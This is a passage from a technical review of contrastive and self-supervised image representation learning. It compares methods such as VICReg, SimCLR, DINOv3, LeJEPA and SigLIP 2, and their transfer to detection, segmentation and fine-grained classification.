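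Adding up all squared products between images, including each image with itself, gives the same total as doing so for dimensions. Separating out the self-products leaves

$$L_{\text{dims}}+\sum_{a}\|r_a\|^4 = L_{\text{images}}+\sum_{i}\|z_i\|^4.$$

For four evenly spaced images on a circle of radius 1, the penalty on dimensions is 0, the penalty on images is 4, and both sides of the equation equal 8. If all four images sit at the point (1, 0), the penalty on images rises to 12, but the penalty on dimensions stays at 0 because the second dimension is always zero and so does not correlate with the first. Decorrelation alone therefore does not penalise this collapse, so VICReg also needs its variance term.

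When all embeddings have norm 1 and all the lists $r_a$ have equal norm, the extra sums are constants, so the two penalties differ by a fixed amount and have the same minimisers. Real methods usually normalise in only one direction. SimCLR fixes the norm of each embedding, while VICReg controls the spread of each dimension. Garrido and colleagues' bounds on the resulting discrepancy are wide, but in practice the sums of norms stayed below ten times their lower limits.

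The theorem also concerns squared similarities, which are smallest when embeddings are at right angles, whereas the InfoNCE loss falls further when they point in opposite directions. This difference seems to matter little, since a version of SimCLR that used absolute similarities reached 68.71% on ImageNet, against 68.61% for the usual version. BYOL and SimSiam fit the framework less well because they do not prevent collapse by penalising the embeddings.

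In the main experiment, the researchers turned VICReg into SimCLR one step at a time. They first replaced its squared penalty with exponentials like those in InfoNCE, then applied the new penalty to images instead of dimensions. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data.

| Method | What the penalty compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Dimensions, with squares | 68.13% |
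| VICReg with exponentials | Dimensions | 68.00% |
| Contrastive version of VICReg | Images | 67.92% |
| SimCLR, original settings | Images | 66.33% |
| SimCLR, retuned | Images | 68.61% |

Switching from comparing dimensions to comparing images, the change the theorem covers, lowered accuracy by 0.08 points. SimCLR's apparent disadvantage disappeared once it had VICReg's projection head, a temperature of 0.15 and a better learning rate. Popular implementations of SimCLR had also scaled the gradients wrongly when training on several processors. A larger projection head added 3.5 to 4 points to both VICReg and its contrastive version, far more than any change of penalty did. After 1,000 training passes, a variant of SimCLR reached 72.6% and VICReg 73.3%, a gap that Garrido and colleagues attribute to tuning.

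Much of the older rivalry between the two families was therefore about engineering. Negatives are one way to keep embeddings varied, but a batch of images contains enough information to do so without them. Telling images apart is still relevant, however. The VICReg network that Ben-Shaul and colleagues examined could match almost every view to its source image, although its loss does not explicitly include that task. An encoder can usually do this if its embeddings are well spread and change little between views of the same image.

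### One class per image

If negatives are dispensable, so apparently are positive pairs. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Train a One-Million-Way Instance Classifier for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, returned in 2021 to the oldest form of the task, an ordinary classifier with one output for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Their loss looks like InfoNCE, except that a learned weight vector for each photograph takes the place of the second view:

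$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(w_j,z_i)/\tau)},$$

where $N$ is now the size of the whole dataset. Every other photograph acts as a negative at every step. Earlier researchers had found this impractical, so Liu and colleagues divided the weight vectors among 64 processors.

The plain classifier with a projection head reached 67.3% accuracy after 200 passes. Comparing each photograph with a random sample of 65,536 others instead of all of them lowered this to 65.5%. Two refinements then raised it to 68.2%. One started each weight vector at the photograph's features in an untrained network, which raised accuracy after ten passes from 12.4% to 27.4% but made hardly any difference by the end. The other moved a fifth of each label's weight to the 100 most similar photographs, so that near-duplicates and photographs likely to be of the same class no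 longer counted as entirely wrong answers. This added 0.6 points. Removing the projection head lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

After 1,000 passes the classifier scored 71.4%, compared with 71.1% for MoCo v2 and 69.3% for SimCLR, all with a ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on instances and accuracy on classes. Chen and colleagues had found no such correlation among their six encoders, but they varied the temperature and the normalisation, which change how hard the loss is to minimise.

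DIET ("datum index as target"), a later method by Randall Balestriero, is even simpler. It uses each image's position in the dataset as its class label and applies an ordinary linear classifier directly to the encoder's output, with no projection head. On small datasets such as CIFAR-100, its features were often comparable with those of more elaborate methods.

Plain classification still compares images, since the weight vectors compete for probability. But it shows that components of contrastive learning such as paired views, queues and second encoders are convenient rather than necessary. Together with the results without negatives, it suggests that training helps by keeping each image's features stable under augmentation while keeping features varied across the dataset. This explanation may be too narrow, because directional CDNV fell in much the same way for MAE, which reconstructs hidden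 patches and is not explicitly trained to do either.

### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent encoder trained on images alone is DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled to 6.7 billion weights. Its main training phase minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}.$$

The first term is the prototype loss for whole images, using SwAV's balancing procedure instead of DINO's running average. The second, iBOT, hides patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them. The KoLeo term spreads features evenly within groups of 16 images, so a small part of the loss still pushes the features of different images apart, similar to the uniformity metric.

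Long training with this loss kept improving classification but damaged the features of individual patches. On a segmentation test, where a linear layer labels each part of a picture, performance declined after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a fourth term, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. On the ADE20k dataset, the segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. A loss that improves the single vector summarising an image can evidently harm the features of its parts.

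Balestriero and LeCun took the opposite route and removed almost everything. LeJEPA has no negatives, predictor, teacher or prototypes, only two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeJEPA}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}.$$

The prediction term pulls all views of an image towards the average embedding of its larger crops. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random lines and measures how far the values on each line are from a standard normal distribution. If every projection is standard normal, the whole distribution is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, which is roughly the shape InfoNCE produces. Checking only the mean and variance on each line would give VICReg in the limit of many lines. An encoder that mapped every image to one of four points on a circle could pass this weaker check but not the full Gaussian check.

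With a large vision transformer, LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet. In its ablations, the choice of views affected accuracy far more than the precision of the safeguard. Using 2,048 lines instead of 512 changed accuracy by roughly one point at most, but using two large crops instead of one, with four views in total, raised it from 53.1% to 72.3%. For this method, at least, a lower training loss is a fair sign of better features. The loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with accuracy, and nearly 0.99 after Balestriero and LeCun divided it by a power of $\lambda$ that suited the data.

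Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both SIGReg's safeguard against collapse and its target of isotropic embeddings. They confined batches of 256 embeddings, each with 64 dimensions, to a subspace and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Every batch that used only 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90% of those that used only 32. Projecting the embeddings onto more lines did not help, but using larger batches did.

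Their objection to the target concerns the lengths of embeddings. In a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, length and direction are independent. But if all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the prediction term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$. Suppose a clear photograph has a disagreement of 0.1 and an ambiguous one 0.4, and one embedding must have length 1 and the other length 2. The sum is 0.8 if the clear photograph has the longer embedding and 1.7 if the ambiguous one does. Training therefore shortens the embeddings of ambiguous images, although SIGReg opposes this.

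Das and Chaudhari's replacement for SIGReg, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately and lets them depend on each other. It scored 82.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against 78.9% for SIGReg. Unlike SIGReg, which doesn't compare images, PolarReg controls directions by computing the similarity between every pair of images in the batch and comparing these values with what an even spread would give.

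### Where contrastive losses remain standard

Contrastive training still dominates when images have to match text. CLIP uses InfoNCE with a photograph and its caption as the positive pair. SigLIP 2, described by Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, asks a separate yes-or-no question about every combination of image and text in the batch. With similarity $s_{ij}$, a learned offset $b$, and $y_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, each combination contributes

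$$\log\big(1+e^{-y_{ij}(s_{ij}/\tau+b)}\big).$$

SigLIP 2's image-text loss has no softmax, so it scores each pair independently, but mismatched pairs still serve as negatives. A batch of about 32,000 matched pairs supplies roughly a billion negatives. From the start, SigLIP 2 also trains a decoder to write captions and locate the regions they describe. For the last fifth of training, it adds a teacher-student loss and masked prediction, which improve the features of individual patches. At one common model size, SigLIP 2 assigned 79.1% of ImageNet photographs to the right class name without training on the labels, compared with 76.7% for the first SigLIP. The training data also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the new losses alone.

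*TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Google DeepMind encoders trained on the sum of InfoNCE on images and captions, the DINO loss, and a modified iBOT loss that covers visible patches as well as hidden ones. The change to iBOT alone raised the score for text-based segmentation on ADE20k from 3.5 to 17.6. DINO-style training normally needs a slowly changing copy of the entire encoder as a teacher. TIPSv2 could keep a slow copy of only the projection heads, because the contrastive loss on captions, with its negatives, already prevents collapse in most cases. This nearly halved the number of weights to train.

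Contrastive losses probably persist here because the proxy task is close to the final use. Someone who searches a photo library with a sentence needs the system to pick the right image out of many, which is what it was trained to do. The same is true of text embedding models for search, which commonly use InfoNCE with a query and a relevant passage as the positive pair and other passages as negatives. Even though DINOv3 learns from images alone, it is linked to language by a text encoder trained with a contrastive loss to match the frozen image features.

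When images and captions have separate encoders, the loss can fall if all images move away from all captions, since that lowers the similarity of every mismatched pair. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, isolated this effect by giving two encoders the same starting weights and the same kind of images, handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' embeddings separated almost immediately. Drawing some negatives from the same encoder reduced the gap, and in CLIP it improved classification by class name on all four benchmarks tested.

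### Objective, data and scale

Leading encoders differ in size and training data as well as in their losses, so ranking them gives poor evidence about objectives. Das and Chaudhari collected results that allow a fairer comparison. All the encoders in this table are vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16) trained on ImageNet without labels.

| Method | Main safeguard against collapse | Passes | ImageNet accuracy |
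|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Negatives | 300 | 76.7% |
| DINO | Teacher and prototypes | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | The same, plus masked patches | 400 | 79.8% |
| VISReg (a variant of LeJEPA) | Batch statistics on random lines | 400 | 75.7% |
| PolarReg | Lengths and pairwise similarities | 400 | 76.7% |

The contrastive method ranks in the middle, and the scores span about four points. Some of that spread must come from differences in views and tuning. The clearest gain comes from masked prediction, which adds a new task for the patches, and not from any particular way of avoiding collapse.

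Training data can have a larger effect. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss on raw web images and on their curated mixture. Curation raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet, and from 70.1% to 87.0% on the plant and animal species of iNaturalist 2021. Part of the gain comes from selecting data that suits the tests, because the mixture includes ImageNet itself and images chosen for their resemblance to standard datasets.

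Using a larger model without curating the images was less effective. Web-DINO used the DINOv2 recipe to train a model with 7 billion weights on uncurated images. It scored 85.9% on ImageNet and 42.7 on ADE20k, while DINOv2, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 87.3% and 49.5. SigLIP 2, which has a very different objective from Web-DINO, also scored 42.7 on ADE20k, while DINOv3, a close relative of Web-DINO, reached 55.9.

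Comparisons that fix only the architecture are easy to over-interpret. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) tested encoders of the same size on outdoor scenes. Self-supervised and masked-image pretraining outperformed contrastive image–text pretraining, with 4.7 points between the best and worst results. The report reasonably attributes this gap to pretraining alone, but pretraining includes the images as well as the loss.

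The ranking of encoders changes again when the encoder feeds a language model that answers questions about pictures. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found no objective that led in every category. WebSSL, the self-supervised family that includes Web-DINO, was best on general and visual questions. An encoder trained together with the language model, without pretraining, was best on factual knowledge and on reading text and charts.

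## Transfer to detection, segmentation and unfamiliar images

Many uses of computer vision require an object's location as well as its class. Object detection draws a box around each object and names it, and semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Contrastive encoders began to beat label-trained ones at detection around 2020, which suggested that ImageNet's million labels might do more harm than good. Later experiments found that contrastive pretraining helped detectors place their boxes precisely, but that much of its lead on other tests came from the projection head and that it was poor at telling similar species apart.

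### A small lead on one dataset

Nanxuan Zhao and colleagues pretrained two ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet for 200 passes, one with MoCo v2 and the other with labels. They then fine-tuned every layer on three tasks. The detection scores below are average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most objects and makes few false detections. Cityscapes consists of street scenes and uses the same overlap score as ADE20k. All scores are out of 100.

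| Test | Contrastive | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| VOC detection | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| COCO detection | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Cityscapes segmentation | 78.6 | 78.8 |

The contrastive encoder did better only on VOC, and the differences on COCO and Cityscapes are too small to interpret. Zhao and colleagues suggest that performance on those two datasets depends more on high-level information about what things are. Fine-tuning on COCO also took ten times as many steps as on VOC, which gave the detector more time to make up for weak starting weights.

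Even the contrastive network's lead on VOC depended on how thoroughly the supervised network was trained. The first version of MoCo scored 46.6 against the supervised network's 42.4, a lead of 4.2 points. In the comparison above, where both networks trained with strong augmentations for 200 passes, the lead was 2.3 points. Training the supervised network for 400 passes reduced it to 0.8, although the contrastive network might also have improved with more training.

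To measure the effect of each augmentation, the researchers added them one at a time.

| Augmentations so far | Contrastive, ImageNet | Contrastive, VOC | Labels, ImageNet | Labels, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 6.4 | 32.3 | 70.9 | 43.4 |
| + crops | 53.0 | 43.2 | 77.5 | 45.5 |
| + colour changes | 62.7 | 45.7 | 77.4 | 45.9 |
| + random greyscale | 66.4 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 46.4 |
| + blur | 67.5 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |

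With flips as the only augmentation, the contrastive encoder learned almost nothing about ImageNet's classes, while the label-trained encoder came within three points of its best VOC score. Labels determine which differences between images a classifier can ignore, but in instance discrimination only the augmentations determine this. Adding cropping alone raised the contrastive encoder's score by 47 points on ImageNet and 11 on VOC.

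### Precise boxes and whole objects

A detection benchmark counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a dog is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far left. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The prediction is correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.75. AP averages the results over a range of thresholds.

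At an overlap threshold of 0.5, both encoders scored 76.8 on VOC. At 0.75, the contrastive encoder scored 52.7 and the label-trained one 48.9. The contrastive encoder's lead therefore came from placing boxes more accurately, not from finding or naming more objects. Zhao and colleagues sorted the false detections by cause and found that badly placed boxes made up a larger share after pretraining with labels. Extending the training with labels to 400 passes put that encoder ahead at the lower threshold, with 78.0, but left it two points behind at the higher one.

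They then tried to rebuild photographs from the features. For each photograph, they adjusted an untrained image-generating network until the encoder gave its output nearly the same features as the original. Images rebuilt from contrastive features showed the whole scene, with objects at the right size and in the right place but often in the wrong colours. Images rebuilt from label-trained features had large unrecognisable areas. Over 1,000 images, a measure of perceptual difference from the original averaged 5.59 for MoCo and 6.43 for the label-trained network. The features came from a 7 by 7 grid of positions, before the network averages them into one embedding, which helps to explain why they still contained information about position after training with random crops.

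Zhao and colleagues concluded that training on labels concentrates the features on whatever identifies a class. A dog's head may be enough to recognise a dog, but a detector also has to find the tail. In instance discrimination, any part of the scene might help to tell one photograph from another, so it is useful to encode more of it, although feature suppression can limit this benefit.

### Pretraining on faces and synthetic streets

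If detection depended on learning what the target objects look like, pretraining on images of other things should hurt it badly. The next table shows results after contrastive pretraining on five datasets. For comparison, the last column shows VOC detection after supervised pretraining on each dataset's own labels, such as the identity of each face.

| Pretraining images | Number | ImageNet | VOC | COCO | Cityscapes | VOC, labels |
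|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,000 | 67.5 | 48.5 | 38.7 | 78.6 | 46.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 128,000 | 58.9 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 78.1 | 42.4 |
| Places | 2,449,000 | 57.1 | 46.7 | 38.4 | 78.8 | 39.1 |
| Faces | 163,000 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 76.8 | 37.5 |
| Synthetic streets | 365,000 | 13.5 | 37.4 | 36.1 | 75.6 | 40.2 |

Pretraining on faces lowered performance on VOC by only 3.2 points, even though faces have almost nothing in common with most of the objects in VOC. Zhao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly transfers low-level and mid-level features, which all photographs share, rather than knowledge of particular objects.

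They treat 3.2 points as a small loss, but it is larger than the 2.3-point lead over pretraining with labels that they set out to explain. Most of the loss probably comes from using fewer images, since pretraining on a tenth of ImageNet did hardly better on VOC than pretraining on faces. But on COCO and Cityscapes, pretraining on faces scored more than a point below pretraining on that sample, so the content of the images had some effect. Content mattered much more when pretraining used labels. A network trained to identify the same faces scored 37.5 on VOC, nearly nine points below one trained on ImageNet's labels.

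Pretraining on synthetic streets gave the worst contrastive results on every test, even on Cityscapes, which also consists of street scenes. This fits the conclusion about low-level features, because rendered images differ from photographs in their fine detail. It is less likely that streets are simply too alike to teach an encoder much. In *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) pretrained MoCo v2 on 90,000 photographs of real streets, and the model scored 70.1 on Cityscapes, the same as with 118,000 ImageNet photographs. A randomly initialised network scored 65.0.

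Shared low-level features can explain why the choice of photographs matters so little, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these features do not explain why contrastive pretraining should outperform supervised pretraining.

### Within-class variation or a missing projection head

Their explanation was that ordinary training on labels pulls all images of a class together and so discards what is particular to each one. To test it, they removed same-class negatives from MoCo's loss, as Luthra and colleagues later did with SimCLR-style training. This improved every score slightly. For MoCo v2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.9%, VOC detection from 48.5 to 48.8, COCO detection from 38.7 to 39.4, and Cityscapes from 78.6 to 78.8.

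The improvement on ImageNet depended on the temperature. With a million negatives, removing those of the same class added 2.0 points when the temperature was 0.1 but only 0.1 points when it was 0.2. This agrees with the gradient calculation for same-class negatives.

The filtered loss also did well on new classes. Zhao and colleagues pretrained small networks on 64 mini-ImageNet classes, then tested them on five new classes with five labelled images of each. The filtered loss scored 77.2%, against 74.5% for ordinary training on labels and 73.3% for MoCo v2. Ordinary training on labels was best on the original 64 classes.

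*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 12 classification datasets, including satellite images, skin lesions, sketches and textures. With frozen features, every contrastive method had a higher average than cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The best method combined MoCo's loss with supervised contrastive training and beat cross-entropy by 5.6 points. Stronger augmentations raised the cross-entropy average by only 0.2 points, so they were not the reason for the gap. But fine-tuning the whole network on all the labelled data almost eliminated the gap, leaving cross-entropy at 88.1% and MoCo at 88.4%.

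Islam and colleagues also attributed the better transfer to variation within classes. Classes formed looser clusters in plots of the embeddings after contrastive training. When they added MoCo's loss to cross-entropy, ImageNet accuracy was highest with equal weights, while average transfer was highest with twice as much weight on MoCo's loss. Looser classes are not necessarily harder to separate if their directional CDNV stays low.

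However, the contrastive networks in both studies (MoCo v2 and the supervised contrastive network) also had a nonlinear projection head during training, and the cross-entropy network did not. *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of the head from that of the loss. The table gives the average accuracy of linear probes on the same 12 datasets.

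| Training on ImageNet's labels | Without head | With head |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.9% | 81.7% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 67.1% | 80.8% |

Adding a head improved transfer with either loss, but switching from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss made it worse, with or without a head. MoCo v2, which has a head and uses no labels, averaged 79.7% after somewhat longer training. On frozen features, MoCo v2 therefore lost its advantage over ordinary classification once the classification network also had a head.

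The head mattered just as much when the new classes were very different from the pretraining classes. Yizhou Wang and colleagues pretrained on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly of living things, and tested on 348 classes of man-made objects. After 300 passes, adding a head raised accuracy from 54.4% to 64.1% for cross-entropy and from 39.0% to 62.3% for BYOL. Much of this benefit may not depend on the head's weights. In a separate comparison after 100 passes, inserting only normalisation and a ReLU activation before the classifier raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.5%, while a complete head reached 62.5%.

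The head may still help by preserving within-class variation. Without a head, the original classes kept tightening relative to the distances between them, and accuracy on the new classes began to fall after about 210 passes. With a head, the features before it kept more variation, and accuracy on the new classes continued to improve. The tightening can happen in the head instead. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but the experiment shows that a network can keep this variation without instance discrimination.

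A comparison by Yizhou Wang and colleagues weakens the idea that contrastive encoders transfer better because their low-level features are better. They placed classifiers after each of five stages, and label-trained features did better on new classes than those of BYOL and both versions of MoCo in the first four. Label-trained features fell behind BYOL and MoCo v2 only at the last stage. Islam and colleagues had found that the first three stages were very similar across all their networks, with a centred kernel alignment above 0.9, while the last stages differed greatly.

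However, the head may not explain why contrastive models place boxes more accurately. Yizhou Wang and colleagues reported COCO scores of 40.7 for cross-entropy with a head and 39.4 for BYOL, but no results for VOC, where the contrastive lead had been largest. The first version of MoCo has no nonlinear head but scored 50.1 at the strict VOC threshold, against 48.9 for the label-trained network of Zhao and colleagues. Some of the advantage in placing boxes may therefore come from instance discrimination itself.

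### What ImageNet accuracy predicts

The results for faces suggest that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of detection performance. The encoder trained on faces was 19 points worse on ImageNet than the one trained on a tenth of ImageNet, but only 0.2 points worse on VOC.

In *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested the relationship in 735 experiments with 30 encoders and 20 tasks. They froze the encoders and trained a small network for each task. Some tasks were about what an image shows, such as naming a scene, and others about its structure, such as counting objects or estimating depth.

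ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on other tasks that involve naming the content of a whole image, as Marks and colleagues also found later. For other kinds of task, the correlation was weaker and sometimes negative. It was most negative for tasks about the structure of a whole image, such as counting its objects or determining how the camera moved. Those tasks used much the same kind of classifier and loss as ImageNet classification, so the output format cannot explain the difference.

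SwAV was generally better than MoCo v2 at classifying whole images, but MoCo v2 tended to be better at predicting a value or label for each pixel. Part of the difference came from SwAV's multi-crop augmentation, which adds several small crops to the usual two views. Adding multi-crop to MoCo v2 brought most of its results closer to SwAV's and made some pixel-level results worse.

Kotar and colleagues also report that the best self-supervised encoder beat the label-trained one on every task except ImageNet, a newer ImageNet test set and breeds of cats and dogs. This comparison overstates the general advantage of self-supervision, because they selected the best of many self-supervised encoders for each task and compared it with a single label-trained one. In the same study, Zhao and colleagues' filtered version of MoCo beat ordinary training on labels on most tasks but was far behind SwAV.

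These encoders are now old, but DINOv3 needed Gram anchoring to resolve a similar conflict between classification and segmentation.

### Similar species and other kinds of image

Contrastive features were much weaker when classes differed only in small details. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on a million images from each of four datasets and tested every encoder on all four. iNat21 contains 10,000 species of plants and animals, and GLC20 contains aerial images. The scores are linear-probe accuracies, except for GLC20, where they are mean average precision.

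| Pretraining images | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places | GLC20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Places | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| GLC20 | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |
| Full training on labels | 79.1 | 74.1 | 53.9 | 82.6 |

SimCLR scored four points below full supervised training at classifying places, but 30 points below at classifying species. Supervised training had some advantages, since it adjusted the whole network and used all 2.7 million iNat21 images. But when Cole and colleagues scored the same predictions at coarser levels, the gap on iNat21 shrank, and the two methods were about equally good at telling plants from animals. The gap also widened for finer classes on ImageNet. Researchers had designed the augmentations for ImageNet, so the problem may not be that colour distortion removes details that distinguish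 species. Cole and colleagues suggest that SimCLR misses subtle details because they contribute little to telling random photographs apart.

Each encoder did best on images like those it had trained on, which limits how general contrastive features are. Adding other kinds of images to the pretraining set usually made the encoder worse. An encoder pretrained on 250,000 iNat21 images scored 45.1% on species classification, and adding 250,000 ImageNet photographs lowered this to 44.4%. A million images drawn equally from all four datasets gave 41.0%. Variety may make the contrastive task too easy, because a network can distinguish a photograph of a bird from one of a kitchen without learning much about birds.

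Label-trained features did not always transfer better than SimCLR's. Cole and colleagues found that label-trained features scored 43.4% when moved from ImageNet to iNat21, against 38.0% for SimCLR's. From iNat21 to ImageNet, SimCLR's features scored 52.0% and the label-trained ones 49.0%. Training on labels for iNat21's 10,000 species may prepare features for ImageNet more narrowly than training on the photographs alone.

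More recent encoders have overcome the weakness in distinguishing species. DINOv3's training recipe, applied to curated images, did better on iNat21 than the fully supervised training by Cole and colleagues. This shows that self-supervised training can learn fine distinctions, but not that instance discrimination alone could do as well, because DINOv3 used a far larger model, more data and a different loss.

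### Several objects in one photograph

Photographs with several objects seem to pose a problem for instance discrimination, because two crops of the same image may show different things, like the mug and the food in Aubret and colleagues' example. ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, so researchers suspected that contrastive training depended on such images.

Van Gansbeke and colleagues pretrained MoCo v2 on 118,000 images from either ImageNet, which averages 1.7 objects per image, or COCO, which averages 7.3. With frozen features, each encoder did better on tests whose images resembled its pretraining data. COCO pretraining was 6.3 points worse than ImageNet pretraining on pet breeds but 5.1 points better on VOC classification, where a photograph may contain several objects. After fine-tuning, COCO pretraining was as good or slightly better on all the segmentation, detection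 and depth tests they report. Making some ImageNet classes much more common than others did not hurt the features.

One reason is that the standard recipe rarely produces two crops that don't overlap. Forcing the crops to overlap less raised the training loss but left transfer about the same. The researchers suggest that even separate parts of a photograph share useful properties, such as viewpoint and lighting.

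Still, the loss never asks the encoder to distinguish objects within one photograph, which a detector has to do. If two similar dogs stand side by side, many vision transformers give their patches almost the same features. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *CoViT*, therefore moved the contrast inside the image. Their method turns a pretrained transformer's attention maps into rough outlines of objects. For each patch $i$, it finds the least similar patch $j$ within the same outline and the most similar patch $k$ outside it, then minimises

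$$\max\big(s_{ik}-s_{ij}+\alpha,\,0\big),$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\alpha$ is a margin. If the head and tail of one dog have similarity 0.4, the heads of the two dogs have similarity 0.9 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by pulling the head and tail together and pushing the two heads apart. A second loss, similar to InfoNCE, pulls together all the patches within an outline.

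On COCO, the method raised detection scores by 0.9 to 2.6 points across 14 combinations of transformer and detector, and segmentation scores by up to 1.9 points. Only three of the 14 detection results showed the gains of over 2 points that the abstract claims. In ten of the 14, the gain was larger at the 0.75 overlap threshold than at 0.5, so the method mostly helped place boxes more accurately, as contrastive pretraining did on VOC.

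Yisen Wang and colleagues also tested the choice of patches on detecting how people interact with objects. Using neighbouring patches as positives raised the score by 0.6 points, while using the least similar patches within an outline raised it by 2.5. The choice of pairs therefore seems to matter more than the extra training. Final scores varied little, from 34.83 to 34.89, whether the transformer had started from MAE, DINO or CLIP.

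The method depends on outlines that may be wrong. If two dogs touch, their outlines can merge, and the loss will then pull the two dogs' features together instead of separating them.
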